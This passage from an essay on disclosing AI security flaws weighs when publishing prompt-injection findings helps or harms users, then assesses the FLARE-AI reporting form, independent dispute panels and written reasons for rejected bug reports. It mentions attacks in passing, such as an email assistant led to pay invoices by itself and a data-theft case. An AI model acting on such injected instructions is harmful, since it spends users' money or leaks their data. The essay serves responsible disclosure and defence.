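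These findings probably apply best to AI flaws that resemble the ones in the studies, such as Plugin4Shell or the flaw in OpenCode. Each of these comes from a specific mistake, and users stay exposed until they install an update. The findings are less informative about a reworded prompt injection, because an attacker who could write a new one in a day gains little from reading somebody else's. The 2012 study covered only flaws that attackers were already using, so its figures may not be typical even of flaws in ordinary software.

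The harm from publishing depends on the type of finding. The flaw that let the email assistant pay invoices by itself cost users an extra $190,000 a year, or about $520 a day. At that rate, publishing a new wording that lets criminals start one day sooner costs users $520, while publishing a route that criminals would otherwise have needed six months to find costs users $95,000. If the publicity brings the fix forward by three months, it saves users $47,500. Publication therefore reduces harm if it brings the fix forward by more than it brings the attacks forward. If the company still refuses to fix the flaw, publication can reduce harm only if users change their settings or stop using the product.

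Publishing every example also makes serious flaws easier to miss. A reader who has seen ten renamed versions of the same trick may skip an article about a flaw that needs an urgent update. Security companies still have a reason to publish, because findings attract customers. Tenable grouped seven vulnerabilities and techniques under the name HackedGPT, though it had already published some of them separately. In the same article, it acknowledged that prompt injection is a known issue that developers probably won't fix systematically soon. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so Bargury's visible demonstrations also advertise the company.

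If a declined report contains only a new wording of a known attack, I think a short description is usually enough, and the researcher may not need to publish if similar demonstrations against the same product already exist. A new way to reach a user's money or files deserves a full account, including what users can do about it.

### Sending one report to everyone

Researchers have proposed several ways to make reporting depend less on a single developer. FLARE-AI, an open-source system that Longpre and colleagues presented in June 2026, lets someone write one report and send it to many recipients.

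The reporter first says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system doesn't accept the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise it shows only the questions relevant to that kind of flaw. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30. The reporter can download the report or send it to developers, coordinators and public databases in a format their software can read. By default the system keeps no copy.

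Longpre and colleagues designed the FLARE-AI form after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Security researchers tried early versions by filing real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to changes such as clearer terms and an "unknown" option. These sessions tested whether people could use the form. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future work.

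FLARE-AI could help most with flaws that affect several models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so a researcher who tells only one company may leave the others exposed. If eight developers and a coordinator receive the same report on the same day, the coordinator can see who fixes the flaw, who declines, and whether each developer excuses its own product by pointing to the others. A dated copy held by an outside organisation would also help a researcher show when they reported a problem that a developer later describes as already known.

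A single form that sends a report to many recipients wouldn't correct a wrong verdict, because each developer still decides what to do with its copy. The terms of a bounty programme would also still apply, so sending a copy to a public database could break a promise of secrecy. The form could also spread bad reports to dozens of recipients, including the kind of AI-generated junk that overwhelmed Google's reviewers. Security researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted warned that near-identical reports could flood the system, and suggested software that recognises reports with the same meaning.

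Reporting forms lack a question about what an attacker could do without the flaw. Longpre and colleagues compared the kinds of information that reporting systems collect, such as severity, evidence and the access an attacker needs, and this isn't among them. FLARE-AI's developers could easily add the question. Researchers may exaggerate their answers, but staff would at least have a stated baseline to dispute.

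### Independent review and written reasons

Only an outside reviewer could directly correct a developer's verdict. Binreaper proposes that bounty platforms make the final decision when a researcher disputes the developer's verdict, and that the report become public unless someone shows it is invalid. Binreaper also points out that companies pay the platforms, which gives platforms little reason to side with researchers. This is a good argument against letting platforms decide disputes.

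An independent panel would be more credible, and the idea has a small precedent. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, participants in the Generative Red Team 2 exercise were told what a model was for and which flaws counted. They had to submit statistically valid evidence, and an independent panel handled disputes. Longpre and colleagues cite this as proof that the process is feasible. But everyone involved had accepted the rules in advance, and no company faced an expensive redesign if it lost.

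A permanent panel could check whether a flaw breaks a promise the developer made, whether the attack works, and whether the claimed alternative route exists. It would have caught the mistake in Rehberger's case quickly. It would have more trouble with LayerX's calendar attack, where both sides agreed on the facts but disagreed about the user's responsibility. The panel could still say how much risk the attack adds and leave the question of responsibility open. It would need access to confidential details and enough staff to avoid adding another long wait, so it would probably have to take only serious flaws or those that affect several products. The CVE programme's dispute process already provides some outside review, but it decides whether a flaw gets a public record, not whether the developer must fix it.

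Giving written reasons would take much less work. HackerOne already tells security teams in its documentation that they should explain why a report is invalid. Rehberger received a reason within the hour. It didn't prevent a bad decision, but it made clear that the dispute was over whether data theft counts as a model safety issue. "Out of scope" alone would have been much harder to answer. Likewise, if staff consider another route equivalent, naming it would let the researcher test whether it is.
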